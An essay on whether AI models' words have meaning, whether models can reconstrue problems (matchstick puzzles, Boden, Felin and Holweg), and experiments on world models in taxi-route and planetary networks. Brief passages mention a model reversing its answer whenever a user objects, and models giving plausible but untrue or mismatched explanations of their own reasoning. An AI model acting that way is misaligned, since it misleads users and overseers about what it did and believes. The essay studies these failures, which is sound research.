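Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to mean something to it. An earlier version of their paper discusses CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP links word vectors to picture vectors, which gives it a little sensorimotor grounding, but they found nothing in its training that would give its states the function of tracking the world. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps and other software moves a robot. The language model never learns from whether the apple arrives, so the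 robot's body adds no meaning to its words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these with a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues. An agent in a virtual room looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names as text, such as "a dax". It then had to find and pick up the dax after the objects had moved, and was rewarded if it succeeded. Because this success shaped the agent's internal states behind the word, Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the word refers to something in the virtual room.

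Coelho Mollo and Millière see something similar in recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models jointly on images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of movements. Training preserves at least some of their internal states because those states help the system choose actions that work. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's criteria, the case for meaning is stronger in these models than in a language model with a camera added.

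Harnad's standard is much higher, since he requires a robot whose abilities with words and with things are indistinguishable from a normal person's. He admits that nobody knows how many senses or what kind of body this would take. It isn't obvious why he requires so much. If about a thousand words are enough to define the rest, a robot that could recognise and handle what those words stand for would already have the foundation it needs, long before anyone could mistake it for a person. Researchers could measure how close present robots are to a thousand categories.

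In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) argue that the order in which models learn prevents them from building deep, grounded knowledge, even when the data include pictures and actions. Children build complicated concepts on simple ones, while models are trained on enormous amounts of data in random order. Cojocariu makes a related complaint, that adding a camera to a system that learns from huge batches of data does not give it a history of encounters. Argument alone cannot establish either claim, because two systems can reach the same ability by different routes. Developers could train otherwise identical models, one in a childlike order and one in a random order, and compare them.

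A trained model can be embedded in a larger system, such as an AI agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such an agent carries the content, or whether only the whole agent does. Even if a camera connects the whole agent to a room, the frozen model inside it may not have a state about that room. They also suspect that a model's states may be about features of the world that people have no concepts for. A state could then be well grounded and still not be about anything we would call a city.

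### Reference without understanding

Argument alone can show that some quick conclusions don't follow. Having seen only text doesn't imply that a system's words refer to nothing, unless reference requires direct contact, and that requirement would also rule out most people's references to uranium or Peano. Having a camera doesn't imply that its words are grounded either, as CLIP and SayCan illustrate. Argument can't establish whether a particular network contains a state for Kazakhstan's capital, whether the network uses it, or what training selected it for. If teleosemantics is correct, those are the facts that matter, and finding them requires empirical study.

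Argument can't settle which theory is right either. Someone who thinks meaning requires experience won't be persuaded by a model that meets conditions that leave experience out. On present evidence, I think there is a fairly good case that some models' words refer, mainly because the rival requirements would also deny reference to too much of what people say. The case is weaker for intrinsic meaning in Harnad's sense, which is supposed to be meaning *for* the system.

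Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may not understand those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand language or have any conception of truth. They suggest that a model's internal states are like the brain cells that represent edges without understanding them. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. A model might likewise refer to Astana and correctly report that its winters are severe, without understanding that a city so far from the sea loses heat quickly when the sun is low. To test whether it understands this, one would have to ask it what Astana's winters would be like if the city were on the coast.

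## What it takes to reinterpret what one already knows

One can work out how cold Astana would be on the coast by applying what one already knows to a changed case. Sometimes, though, what one knows hinders the solution, and one has to represent the situation differently, which is called reconstrual. Critics who deny that machines can do this usually have scientific revolutions in mind, but psychologists have studied it on a much smaller scale, with puzzles that take a few minutes.

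### Getting stuck on matchsticks

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed his theory of representational change to explain why people get stuck on problems that they later solve. They learn nothing new while stuck, so they must have already had the knowledge they needed. According to the theory, past experience leads a person to represent a problem in a way that brings only some of her knowledge to mind, so she considers only some of the possible solutions. If none of those works, she is stuck. When the representation changes, she can draw on other knowledge and may then solve the problem in seconds.

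In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Participants had to make each equation true by moving one stick.

In one puzzle, sticks form the false equation VI = VII + I, or six equals seven plus one. The solver moves a stick from the VII to the VI, which gives VII = VI + I. To think of this, she has to give up a rule she learned at school, that you can't change a number in an equation without making a matching change elsewhere.

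The equation III = III + III, laid out in sticks, is false, and moving sticks between the numerals cannot fix it. The solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. To do this, she has to give up the assumptions that the plus sign is a fixed part of the problem and that an equation must show the result of a calculation. Without the second assumption, "three equals three equals three" becomes an acceptable answer.

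Knoblich and colleagues predicted that an assumption about the whole equation would be harder to give up than one about a single number, because more of the representation depends on it. Other puzzles posed a different difficulty, in which the solver had to see a familiar symbol as separate sticks. Twenty students in Hamburg had five minutes for each puzzle and later tried a second puzzle of each kind.

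| Puzzle and solution | What the solver gives up | Median time, first puzzle of this kind | Median time, second puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I → VII = VI + I | Numbers are fixed | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| XI = III + III → VI = III + III | Numbers are fixed, and X is a single unit | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III → III = III = III | The plus sign is fixed, and an equation reports a calculation | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |

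More than half of the students failed to solve the third puzzle in time. Once they had solved it or heard the answer, they solved puzzles of that kind faster than any others.

A later experiment by Knoblich and colleagues shows more directly that an assumption was the obstacle. Of the students who began with ordinary equations, 94 per cent solved the easy kind and 61 per cent the plus-sign kind. Another group began with puzzles that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which is solved by turning one of them into a plus. All of them solved it. When they then tried the ordinary plus-sign puzzle, 94 per cent solved it, in a median time of 11 seconds, against 175 seconds for the first group. They had already seen that an equation could have two equals signs, so they did not have to give up the assumption that it could have only one.

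Practice can make it harder to reinterpret what one already knows. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites an experiment by Öllinger and colleagues in which people solved 27 puzzles that required changing an X into a V or something similar. Only 10 per cent of them could then solve one that required changing a plus into an equals sign.

Eye movements offer some evidence about when the change happens. Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, recorded where 61 people looked while they worked on a plus-sign puzzle. The 34 per cent who solved it within five minutes looked at the plus sign about as much as the others for most of that time, then much more just before they announced the answer. The group had earlier described this shift as gradual but now argues that the usual statistical method can make a sudden change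 look gradual, so its speed is still in dispute. Everyone who was stuck after five minutes got the hint that they could change the operators too. Although they had now been told which assumption was false, most still couldn't use the hint, and only another 11 per cent of the participants found the solution.

### Kelly, Gadamer and Boden

In 1955, the American clinical psychologist George Kelly based a theory of personality on reconstrual, or the reinterpretation of events. He thought people anticipate events using constructs, which are contrasts such as loyal and disloyal or safe and dangerous. No event requires a particular set of constructs, so a person can always reinterpret it, although some interpretations will help her predict what happens next better than others.

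Kelly also described slot rattling, which is easy to mistake for reconstrual. In slot rattling, a person moves someone or something from one end of a contrast to the other. For example, a manager who thought a colleague was loyal may decide after a quarrel that she is disloyal. He would have reconstrued the quarrel if he had stopped thinking about loyalty and noticed that she was doing two people's work. A language model that reverses its answer whenever a user objects is probably only slot rattling.

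In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that everyone comes to a text with prejudgements, which both make understanding possible and get in its way. A reader guesses at the meaning of the whole, reads each part in that light, and revises the guess when a part doesn't fit. Someone might begin Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* believing it is an economic pamphlet about poverty in Ireland. Then Swift recommends that the poor sell their babies as food. If she concludes that he is joking, she has to reread every earlier sentence, including the calm arithmetic about how many children are available. She may also notice that she had gone along with the arithmetic. Gadamer thought that understanding at its best involves this kind of discovery about one's own outlook.

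*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) applies this tradition to language models. Razeghi reserves understanding for people who have a place in a historical tradition and can answer for their readings. A model produces candidate readings, which a person then adopts, revises or rejects. The danger is that a court or school will treat a fluent reading as the settled meaning, without asking which sources and values it depends on or what other readings are defensible.

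That is sensible advice about using models, but it isn't evidence that they can't revise a reading, because Razeghi deliberately sets aside whether they understand. Gadamer's account allows for a mixed answer. A model has something like prejudgements, since it learned from text that people wrote within their traditions, and during a conversation it can replace its guess about a document when a later page contradicts it. Whether it can discover something about its own outlook is harder to say, because reading Swift leaves a person a slightly different reader, while the model starts its next conversation with the same weights.

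In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a conceptual space from transforming it, a distinction many writers on AI still use. A conceptual space is a structured way of thinking, such as chess, tonal music or Euclidean geometry, whose rules determine which ideas are possible in it. Exploring the space means finding new things that the rules allow, while transforming it means changing a rule to make previously impossible ideas possible. Mathematicians transformed geometry when they dropped Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and Schoenberg transformed European music when he stopped writing in a home key. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The matchstick solution III = III = III transforms a very small space and is new only to the person who finds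 it.

In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's account. *U* is everything one could produce, and *R* is the set of rules that picks out the acceptable items from *U*. Exploration looks for new items that satisfy *R*, while transformation replaces *R* with another set, *R′*. But *R* and *R′* both belong to a larger collection of possible rule sets, so one can also describe transformation as exploration of that collection. A change therefore counts as transformation only relative to the rules the solver was following beforehand.

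This gives a first reply to people who say that machines can't reconstrue, because a program can search over representations as well as solutions. For the matchstick puzzles, it could start with all the school assumptions, look for a permitted move, and drop the narrowest assumption whenever it found none. It would solve the puzzles in the order of difficulty that Ohlsson's theory predicts. Critics will rightly object that the programmer supplied this program's list of assumptions. But a language model can list a problem's assumptions itself if asked, though assumptions that nobody has put into words are harder cases.

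### Powered flight and the evidence against it

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give the best-known argument that language models can't produce new knowledge. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns statistical associations between words that people have already written.
2. It therefore treats as true whatever its training text says most often.
3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing evidence seems to contradict.
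4. To show that such a belief is true, someone needs a causal theory that tells them which experiments to do.
5. A language model has no such theory, so it can only restate what people already think.

They imagine a language model in 1633 that had learned from everything written up to then. The model would call Galileo deluded, because most of the text would place the Earth at the centre of the universe.

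Their longer example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than fifty pounds and that the heaviest fliers take off with difficulty, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed that it was impossible. Otto Lilienthal, who had made many glider flights, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Wilbur Wright had written four years earlier that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

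Felin and Holweg say the Wright brothers succeeded because they asked what makes flight work, while LeConte asked whether it was possible. LeConte had looked at birds' weight, but the Wrights watched how birds position their wings when they turn. This is reconstrual in the full sense, because the Wrights used the same birds as evidence about a different question. They divided flight into problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes.

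The second step is the weakest part of the argument. A model that answered every question with the majority view would predict Galileo's pages badly, so training would push the 1633 model to represent both astronomies. It would probably still endorse the older one if asked, as most educated people would have done. But developers can also reward a model for results. Kepler's 1627 tables, based on a Sun-centred system, predicted planetary positions far better than the older tables did. Training that rewarded a model for correctly predicting where Mercury would appear would have favoured Kepler, however many books disagreed with him.

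The Wrights' belief in flight was compatible with the evidence as a whole. Felin and Holweg write that "no rational Bayesian" should have believed in it. A Bayesian adjusts her confidence in proportion to the evidence, but failed attempts are weak evidence of impossibility, because most early attempts would fail even if flight were possible. She might start at 50 per cent confidence and think that, if flight is possible, each attempt with the designs of the day has a 2 per cent chance of success. After twenty failures she multiplies her odds by 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and her confidence falls only to 40 per cent. The Wrights also had good evidence, including Lilienthal's records, which they checked in their wind tunnel and corrected.

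The calculation doesn't refute a better version of the argument. Bayesian updating distributes confidence among hypotheses that someone has already thought of, and it doesn't produce the hypothesis that the real problem is steering. Felin and Holweg are right that new hypotheses have to come from somewhere. They haven't shown that a language model can't propose them, since recombining words can produce a new hypothesis, and a model whose harness lets it run programs or control instruments can test one. The model most needs a way to choose which unlikely ideas are worth the effort. People find that difficult too. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example that turned out well, but inventors of perpetual motion machines also persisted against the evidence. As Felin and Holweg acknowledge, it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion.

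They describe AI as it was in 2024 and accept that future systems might copy the kind of reasoning they have in mind. As evidence, they cite models' failures on slightly reworded logic puzzles and on François Chollet's puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule. Both are claims about performance, so newer tests can overturn them, including ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's original set.

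### Deciding what matters

A more radical argument is about relevance. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how a program can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. Philosophers turned this into a broader question about how anyone knows what to ignore. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must work out what will happen if it uses a wagon to pull its spare battery out of a room with a time bomb. The robot proves that this won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels. A redesigned robot is blown up while listing the consequences it should ignore.

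Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully solve the problem of picking out what matters. An algorithm needs a well-defined task, with a fixed set of things to take into account. An animal's surroundings have endlessly many features, and it must pick out the relevant ones before it can reason. If another algorithm did this, that algorithm would need a well-defined task of its own, and so on without end. On their view, living things can do it because they have to keep themselves alive. Food, danger and warmth matter to a bacterium because its survival depends on them, and nothing matters to a computer in this way. The paper concludes that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational.

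If they are right, language models can't reconstrue a situation, since that largely means changing one's mind about what matters in it. But the regress applies only to a system that must decide what is relevant before thinking about it. Brains evidently don't work this way, and neither do neural networks. A language model's learned weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, so it ignores the colour of the walls without proving anything about it. It may still ignore the wrong things, but it doesn't fail in the way Dennett's robots do.

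Researchers can also measure how well a model picks out what matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models in ordinary language. Jaeger and colleagues could dismiss even a perfect score on such a test, because the person who wrote the question had already reduced the world to a few sentences. They could add that the model only learned from people what is usually relevant. That is a fair description, and it suggests that models are likely to fail when the features people usually mention are not the ones that matter.

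The claim about staying alive is harder to assess. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much depends on the definition of agency. Language models easily count as agents if agency means processing information and acting on it, but hardly do if it requires a living body engaged with its surroundings. Yet people come to see that the plus sign matters in the matchstick puzzle, even though nobody's survival depends on whether III = III = III is true. Jaeger and colleagues could say that this ability grew out of an older one that did serve survival. But if a matchstick puzzle can become relevant to people this indirectly, they need to explain why things could not also become relevant to a machine through the rewards of its training.

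### Weights that stay fixed

The third argument doesn't depend on any theory of life. If reconstrual means changing how one represents what one knows, and a model's knowledge is in its weights, which are frozen at release, then a released model can't reconstrue anything, whatever it writes.

In the matchstick experiments, students who had met one plus-sign puzzle needed ten seconds for the next. A frozen model could solve the same puzzle in a million separate conversations and still start each one with the assumptions it had at release.

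One reply to the argument from fixed weights is that a model can learn within a single conversation, because its processing depends on all the text so far as well as on its weights. If a user explains that the plus sign will stand for multiplication from now on, the model can answer later questions accordingly, although no weight has changed. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation, and it would be odd to say that he could never see a point differently during one. He had lost the ability to keep the new view. The argument shows that a model with fixed weights has a comparable loss, which is serious but doesn't prevent it from reinterpreting what it knows.

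Stored notes can make up for part of this loss. After the first puzzle, the model could write down that operators can change. But a note is more like a hint than a memory of having solved something. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, people who heard almost exactly those words mostly stayed stuck. Models may be better than people at using such notes, since they learned from text and get all their information about a task as text. But the harness must still find the right note, and a note to check whether the operators can change doesn't help when the false assumption is about something else.

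Developers can also keep training a model on material it has encountered since release, which does change the weights. But new training can damage old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned one set of sums and then lost them while learning another. A reinterpretation also has consequences for many other beliefs, as Swift's reader finds when she goes back to the beginning, and training a model on the new conclusion doesn't guarantee that it will infer those consequences. And if people choose the examples and decide when to retrain, the change is partly their achievement.

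### How seldom people transform a field

Defenders of AI often reply to all three arguments that people rarely transform a field either. Most physicists never change a basic rule of physics, and nobody concludes that they lack understanding. Almost everyone would fail a test of reconstrual that required doing what Copernicus did.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a scientific revolution as proof, but it doesn't show that a machine has the ability. People commonly reinterpret what they know in ordinary ways. More than half of the students in Hamburg and Munich solved the plus-sign puzzle without help, and most adults have realised that they had misunderstood a friend. A fair comparison would give models the same small tasks. Critics can also point out that a physicist has one career, whereas a widely used model draws on most of the published record and takes part in an enormous number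 of conversations. The longer such systems work on open problems without reframing any of them, the less convincing the comparison with an ordinary physicist becomes. Judging this requires deciding which results count as reframing a problem, and mathematicians can reasonably ask whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced does.

### Telling reconstrual from recombination

A solution doesn't show how the solver found it. III = III = III only recombines familiar numerals and equals signs, and most scientific theories also recombine old parts. A program that tried each of the puzzle's thirteen sticks in every position would soon find the answer, but it wouldn't have reinterpreted anything, because it never assumed that the plus sign was fixed.

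So an experimenter first has to show that the solver holds the assumption. Since the matchstick puzzles are probably in language models' training data, she might invent a notation, give the model many problems in which one rule always holds, and then give it one that can be solved only by breaking that rule. If its first attempts all follow the rule, she has evidence that the model assumes it and so has an interpretation to revise. The evidence against the rule should come from the problem itself, such as the failure of every permitted move, and not from a person's hint.

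Next she looks at what changes in the model's behaviour. A model that only withdraws its answer may not have reinterpreted the problem. One that has should start to consider different moves and reassess its earlier work in light of the change. For instance, it might recognise that a problem it had declared impossible has a solution. The model's own account of what it had been assuming is weaker evidence, because it can write a plausible account whether or not the account is true. Experimenters have begun to measure such changes of approach in models that reason at length before they answer.

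The best evidence that a solver has reinterpreted what they know is probably what they can do afterwards. Knoblich and colleagues gave 78 students in Chicago a second set of puzzles that varied in how closely they resembled the first. Some had the same numerals in the same order, and others had different numerals in a different order. The students solved between 95 and 99 per cent of the second set in every condition, though they solved the plus-sign puzzles a few seconds faster when the resemblance was close. Resemblance would probably have mattered much more if they had been reusing pieces of earlier solutions. The benefit was also selective. Students who had begun with double equals signs found the plus-sign puzzles easy from the start, but were hardly better than the others at their first puzzle that required taking an X apart. A model that had given up one particular assumption should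 show the same pattern, with large gains where that assumption was the obstacle and little or none elsewhere. The experimenter could test the model alone and again with stored notes to find out which of the two systems keeps the gain.

She should also include problems for which the old rule is still correct. A solver who turns every plus sign on its side after one success has replaced one habit with another. People who had changed many Xs into Vs formed a similar habit, and as a result nine out of ten couldn't see what to do with a plus sign.

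## Experiments on whether accurate predictions rest on a model of the world

A solver can revise its picture of a problem only if it has one, so several groups of researchers have asked whether systems that predict well use a world model. A world model is an internal representation of how a domain is structured and changes, which the system can use for tasks beyond the one it was trained on. A test score can't show whether a system has one, because the imaginary program LOOK-UP outscored EQUATION using only a table of past measurements.

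In each experiment, researchers train a system or take an existing one, and confirm that it predicts or answers well. They then give it a second task that is easy with the right world model and hard without it. If the system fails, it probably did the first task without using such a model. This inference can be wrong, because a system may have a good world model and fail to use it on the second task.

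### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks of the same general design as language models only on taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and each route as a string of tokens giving the start, the destination and a series of moves such as N or SW. They gave the networks no map and trained them only to predict the next move. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

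The networks' routes were valid between 96 and 99 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is poor evidence that a program has an internal map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The problem is less severe for routes through Manhattan, but it still arises because many intersections allow the same turns.

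Their stricter test compares two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. Both can take the same routes from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The network trained on random wandering did so about half the time, and the other two 10 per cent of the time or less.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, using real streets wherever the moves allowed it. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette, in *Does AI understand?*, that the network "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

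Finally, the researchers added detours. At each move, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on shortest routes with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
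| Trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about forty moves. If the test routes were similar, only about a third of those in the 1 per cent column contained a detour. Success fell by 30 points, so the first network would have failed on nearly every route that contained one.

The network trained on wandering routes did far better, although its map was the one that looked so incoherent. That is odd if incoherence in the map explains the failures.

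### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate internal map in the wandering network. Nearly every intersection had its own pattern of activity, so the researchers could reliably tell where the taxi was. To test whether the network used these patterns, they put the taxi one move from its destination and edited the pattern to represent a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The network then made the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used the patterns of random intersections.

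They also found a separate pattern for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the moves stayed legal but the network had great difficulty reaching distant places.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal moves when it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them separate, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network makes a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mainly late in long rides that are still far from their destination, which hardly ever occurred in training. Test routes began a median of 32 moves from the destination, while training rides began about 9 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the share of rides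 without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

This may also explain why the control with random errors gave a cleaner map. Each random error corrupted a single move, whereas a network that has lost track of its position may then make several moves that fit a different position.

The defence doesn't extend to networks trained on shortest routes, and the original conclusion still holds for them. Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on networks of this kind and could reliably read off the taxi's position at only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections. Almost none of the networks' routes passed a harsher version of the detour test. The network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps. Shortest routes show only a few of the ways to travel between two places, so a network can predict them without learning how the rest of the streets connect.

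The training objective also makes some difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, such a network encoded 95 per cent of the tested street connections, and an ordinary network of the same size encoded 82 per cent. The two handled detours about equally well, so the better map brought little practical benefit.

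### From the paths of planets to the force of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also covers tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict the planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

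They trained a network on planets' positions, recorded at regular intervals, in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. High scores are easy to get over short intervals because planets don't move far. However, the network's average squared error one step ahead was about six thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

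They then gave the network some true values of the gravitational force, trained it further on those, and asked it for the rest. Newton's law says that

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out which law the network's answers followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems it found

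*F* ∝ (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂)

For another sample, symbolic regression found *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. As a control, the researchers gave a simple statistical method the same examples along with the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. From its answers, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times.

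Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find, even for numbers that follow no simple law, so these formulas aren't theories of gravity encoded in the network. The evidence against a Newtonian world model is that the formulas are wrong and inconsistent with one another.

### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on a planet's state, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. A learner with the right world model should generalise in ways consistent with it.

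Their simplest example is a line with five positions. A counter starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to position 2. Suppose the experimenter assigns each position a 0 or a 1 at random and reveals that the first sequence gets a 1. A learner that bases its predictions on the counter's position will predict a 1 for the second sequence too.

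The probe repeats this with a hundred random assignments. Each time, the researchers train a fresh copy of the network on a hundred examples and record its answers to new sequences. Let *φ*(*x*) be the true state that sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) the answer the retrained network gives. The probe combines two measures:

- respecting states: the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′);
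- distinguishing states: 1 minus the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′).

A network must both respect states and distinguish them, because one that always answered 1 would respect states perfectly and distinguish none. On the rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network whose top predictions on the five-position line were always legal scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them.

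The network was more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves, such as 2, 3 and 4, where all three moves are legal. Predicting a legal move required only information about whether the counter was at an end of the line. Networks trained on the board game Othello showed the same tendency. But Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also produces similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, while still telling them apart. A network can therefore group states in this way and still have a good map. The grouping even makes some mistakes harmless, because when the network confuses two intersections, a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

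For planets, the researchers replaced the zeros and ones with simple combinations of the true positions, velocities and masses. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. This shows that the network doesn't readily use these Newtonian quantities when it learns something new. The probe can't show whether the network lacks them or contains them in a form that is hard to use.

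### How to get Newton instead of Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the original study encoded the planets' positions. The study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and had only partly learned the order by the end of training. If the network can't place a planet accurately, it can't work out a distance or a force that depends on the distance squared.

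Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the networks would learn to correct small errors before they grew. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. To see why that matters, take a planet's position **r** at time *t* and a short interval Δ*t*. Its next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*²

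The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last contains the acceleration **a**, which comes from the Sun's pull and bends the path. So two positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. A network given a hundred positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

The networks behaved accordingly. With two past positions, the researchers could read the force from the network's internal states almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately, with an *R*² of about 0.9. With a hundred positions, they could read the ellipse more accurately than the force, with an *R*² of 0.998 compared with about 0.9.

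This shows that the original failure came at least partly from the set-up, since a network of the same general type can represent the force. It is much weaker evidence that prediction by itself leads to physics. The network with the longer memory fitted ellipses and made better predictions, so training for accuracy favoured Kepler's description of the orbits over Newton's. The researchers got a network to represent Newton's force by withholding the planet's history, which they knew to do because they already knew his law. The Sun had the same mass in every example, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. As the researchers point out, the network doesn't state the law; they found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

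### Defining a concept and using it

Taxi routes and orbits have exact rules, so failures are easy to identify. For ordinary concepts, teachers usually rely on a few exam questions to test understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may not work for language models.

People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly, write bad haiku and misjudge other people's, so one good question is enough to expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if anyone who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept.

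An interpretation *f* of a concept classifies every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if the only *f* in *H* that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. But a model's interpretation may lie outside *H*, in which case the model could answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

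An exam made for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things the way people do. A high score still predicts high scores on similar questions, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model can use the material, as an examiner would conclude about a student.

To measure how often this happens, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and just as often to edit an example correctly. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The published rate for this task is 55 per cent because it is doubled so that guessing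 scores 100.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing that. Other failures are less peculiar, such as those on a task that involved deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, with behavioural scientists providing the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would get some of those wrong too. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no informed person would make, but they report no error rate for people on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 27 per cent is specific to models.

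The argument about exams requires only that some failures like the rhyme occur. The rates describe particular models, so researchers would have to measure them again before applying them to the models of late 2026.

### Good results with wrong explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared language models' explanations of their own decisions with results in two engineering tasks. In each round, a model proposed a change, explained why it should help, and then received new measurements.

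| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

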